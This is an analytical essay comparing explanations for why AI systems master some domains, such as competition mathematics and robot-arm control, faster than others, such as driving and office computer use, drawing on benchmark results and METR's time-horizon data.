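A simulator lets a system practise without waiting for the real world. In a two-player game, self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength. Both helped AlphaZero surpass the best chess program within hours.

Poker is just as easy to simulate, since a computer can deal as many hands as researchers want, but it took much longer to master because they lacked a good way to learn from those hands. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the first serious poker program, ORAC, dates from 1983. In 2002 a professional, Gautam Rao, beat the program PsOpti by exploiting its failure to adapt to its opponent. Polaris, which beat a team of professionals, came in 2007, 24 years after ORAC, and used a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays through a simplified version of the game many times, calculates how much better each alternative move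 would have done, and shifts its play towards the better ones.

Robotics is harder to master because simulators leave out some of the physical world. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulated tests are quick and easy to repeat but don't fully capture how objects behave on contact, motor errors or camera noise. Real tests capture all of this, but they are slow, expensive and hard for other laboratories to reproduce.

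Practice in the simulator helps. In Bagherieh and colleagues' experiments on RoboDojo, the success rate rose from 26.4% to 84.1% when the model practised each task and kept written notes of what it had learned, with no change to its weights. But Opus 5.5 beat every specialised robot model on RoboLab-120 without any practice, so practice can't explain that result.

### Human examples

A system can also learn by imitating people, which is easiest in domains where people have left plenty of records. The internet is full of articles, programs and worked mathematics problems, but it has far fewer recordings of office work. *OSWorld 2.0* found that companies rarely share complete workflows, which tend to involve private data, so public material consists mostly of tutorials. This could explain why models learned to write code before they learned office tasks such as submitting an expenses claim.

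Summarizing text is another case where examples seem to have mattered. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* estimates that programs took over 47 years to reach beginner level and another 14 to reach the level of an average person, which they did in 2019. Google's PEGASUS, the program that reached that level, had trained by trying to restore sentences deleted from ordinary documents, which gave it a huge supply of training examples. It then needed relatively few examples of actual summaries. Its summaries were fluent, but programs of the time still often got facts wrong.

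Robotics does not fit this explanation well. The specialised robot models learned from recordings of people operating robots, which should be the most useful examples. Yet on a set of simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts and instructions, one of these models, π₀.₅, succeeded 34.9% of the time after extra training on the benchmark's own demonstrations, while Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, succeeded 95.2% of the time without any. Gemini 4 Argon had seen vastly more human writing and images, so examples may still explain the difference if they can come from other domains.

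### Skills carried over from general models

Once a model can plan, read images and write code, it may need little more to control a robot. Bagherieh and colleagues saw models push a book to the edge of a table to grasp it, and use scales to sort objects by weight, although neither the instructions nor the harness included these techniques. Alex Albert of Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, predicts that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat hand-built ones.

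Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it had never explicitly trained for. But RoboDojo had been public for four months, and outsiders can't check how similar the training tasks were, so the improvement isn't strong evidence that skills carried over from other tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, less than half of Fable 5.2's score, although both are leading models. This gap doesn't rule out a general skill, because Fable 5.2 is also about seven points ahead on the ECI. A lead of that size would produce the same gap if RoboDojo's slope were about 0.21, which is Epoch AI's estimate for ARC-AGI. General capability could therefore explain the whole difference, but so could special training.

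Chess is a better counterexample. Language models still play it far worse than specialised programs, though a lack of chess training is probably part of the reason.

### Money and attention

Companies that expect to sell a skill will hire people and buy computing power to develop it. Computer use fits this pattern. Scores on *OSWorld* rose from 12% to 86% while Anthropic, OpenAI and others were turning computer-use agents into products. On the first ARC-AGI test, the record rose from 20% in 2020 to only about 34% by early 2024. Later that year, after organizers announced a large prize, the best contest entry reached 55.5%.

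AI has taken longer to master driving than funding alone would suggest. Companies were spending heavily on self-driving cars well before the cars earned significant revenue, and METR notes that Waymo was already claiming thousands of miles between interventions in 2017.

Progress also attracts investment. Investors put more money into programming assistants after the assistants began to work, so a correlation between spending and progress wouldn't show which caused the other. METR's study has no spending figures, and without them nobody can estimate how much progress an extra billion dollars buys in each domain.

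### Poor interfaces

A capable system can fail at a task because it operates the interface poorly. *OSWorld* examined 550 failures from its first tests and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The models often had a good plan but clicked in the wrong place. *OSWorld* scores later rose rapidly, as would be expected if clicking was the main obstacle and models got better at it.

METR saw a problem with this explanation at the time. On WebArena, a test of web browsing, models could read the structure of each page as text, but their time horizons were about as short as on OSWorld.

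Clicking errors now account for a much smaller share of failures. Among the 122 genuine failures in Dong and colleagues' sample, 13.9% came from errors in carrying out an action, including picking the wrong spot or button. Bad planning accounted for 35.2%, and failure to check results or react to them for 39.3%. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the screen didn't change. The figures aren't directly comparable with *OSWorld*'s 75%, because Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest error that decided the outcome, and their two AI annotators agreed only moderately about causes. But the difference in counting alone can't explain a fall from three quarters to one seventh.

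The interface still makes a large difference in robotics. A rival harness scored 25.3% with Opus 5.5 on 30 of RoboLab's tasks, while Apple's scored 82.8% with the same model on all 120. How much the interface matters also depends on the model. Without depth sensors or information about camera positions, Opus 5.5 dropped only from 82.8% to 75.8%, because it could work out distances by comparing camera views. The smaller Haiku 5.5 fell from 51.6% to 10.7%. A domain with a bad interface may therefore show little progress for years, then a great deal once models can cope with the interface.

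### Physical action and costly errors

Physical practice happens in real time, and mistakes can injure people. Either could make driving slow to master.

AI systems take longer to master domains where errors are dangerous, because they must be more reliable. Suppose a car has a 50% chance of driving for an hour without a failure. To raise that chance to 99.9% at a constant failure rate, it would need a 50% chance of lasting about 693 hours, which is more than nine doublings away. Those doublings would take nearly 16 years at Tesla's rate, or just over three years at one doubling every four months. Even then, the car would need rescuing about once every thousand hours, so its driver could not safely sleep.

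Rare errors might explain why each doubling of the horizon takes so long, which a higher target doesn't explain. Developers learn from failures, and a better car produces fewer of them. Whenever the horizon doubles, the fleet has to drive twice as far to record the same number of mistakes. A larger fleet or a good simulator could make up for this, so the effect needn't be large.

General models have improved very quickly at controlling robot arms, which is evidence against physical action being the general cause of slow progress. Driving may still be held back because mistakes can do serious harm and drivers must react quickly. A robot arm that drops a cube, by contrast, can pick it up again, and Opus 5.5 could take over three minutes to think in a typical trial.

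### The width of the human range

The time AI takes to go from beginner to expert level also depends on how much people differ in skill. Nearly everyone can recognise a dog, and an expert mainly knows more breeds, whereas a strong amateur at Go has no chance against a champion. AI Impacts' estimates of 3 years for ImageNet and over 30 for Go fit this idea, although the ImageNet estimate depends on one man's score.

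MATH shows that a wide range of human scores doesn't guarantee slow progress. The two people usually quoted for it scored 40% and 90%, a gap of 2.6 logits. On ImageNet, the median volunteer scored 81% and Karpathy about 95%, a gap of 1.5 logits. Yet AI systems crossed the wider gap on MATH in about 27 months and took three years on ImageNet. The comparison is rough, because logits on different tests aren't equivalent units and the human samples are tiny.

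The width of the human range affects how long a system takes to get from one human level to another, but not the underlying rate of improvement. It therefore cannot explain the slow growth of Tesla's horizon, which METR calculated without comparing the car to good or bad drivers.

### Competition mathematics and driving

The table applies all eight explanations to the two domains with the largest difference in METR's rates.

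| Explanation | Competition mathematics | Driving | Predicts faster mathematics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checking | one correct answer per problem | takeovers are easy to count, good judgment is not | yes |
| Cheap practice | each attempt costs only computing | simulators are imperfect and road miles slow | yes |
| Human examples | many worked solutions | much ordinary driving, few near-accidents | unclear |
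| General models | uses the same models as coding and science | specialised software in METR's data | yes |
| Money and attention | a priority for AI companies | heavy spending for many years | unclear |
| Interface | text in, text out | cameras, steering and brakes in real time | yes |
| Costly errors | a wrong answer harms nobody | a wrong turn can kill | yes |
| Human range | very wide | most adults learn to drive | no |

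Five explanations predict the difference METR found. Comparing two domains can't show whether one explanation accounts for most of that difference or all five contribute a little.

Other domains narrow the possible explanations somewhat. Computer use had a poor interface in 2025, but its time horizon grew at about the normal rate, so a poor interface seems to shorten the horizon more than it slows its growth. Robot arms improved quickly once developers connected them to general models, which suggests that cars might too. But cars have to react in a fraction of a second, and the best general models are far too slow for that. Present data can't separate the effect of lacking a general model from the effect of needing fast reactions, because no domain in METR's study has only one of these two features.

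To find out what slows progress in driving, researchers could put successive general models in charge of a simulated car and pause the simulation while the model computes each action. If performance then improved as fast as it has on robot arms, the need for quick reactions would be the likely obstacle. If it improved slowly even with unlimited time, rare situations or poor spatial judgment would be better explanations. Researchers could also demand 99.9% reliability in mathematics, to see how much of the apparent gap between the two domains comes from accepting a 50% success rate in mathematics but not in driving.

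Some of the gap may come from how the two rates were measured. The mathematics rate tracks the best model from any company, while the driving rate tracks one company's cars, based on reports from their owners. A fair comparison would need Waymo's records.

### The domains nobody measures

All these rates come from domains that researchers could measure. They build benchmarks where tasks are cheap to run and easy to score, and the same properties make a domain easy to train for. METR acknowledges this, and adds that people may also choose domains where they expect progress soon after publication. It notes that its data mostly lacks the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

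Even *OSWorld 2.0*, an ambitious benchmark meant to test realistic office work, leaves out tasks that stayed ambiguous or could not be made to work reliably. The paper reports that some occupations are underrepresented as a result. The benchmark is also expensive to run. One full run with Opus 4.8 cost roughly $7,800, or about $72 a task.

Newer tests cover work that older ones left out. Snorkel AI lists best scores of 30.5% for insurance underwriting and 25.1% for financial work, well below the scores on most older benchmarks. Models do poorly at this work, but a single round of scores doesn't measure how fast they are improving.

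The selection of domains also makes it very hard to tell whether automatic checking speeds up mastery, because almost every domain in METR's study has it. To find out, someone would have to pay experts to grade several generations of models on work that has no answer key, such as handing over patients between nursing shifts or deciding whom to hire, and then see whether the scores rose more slowly than in mathematics.
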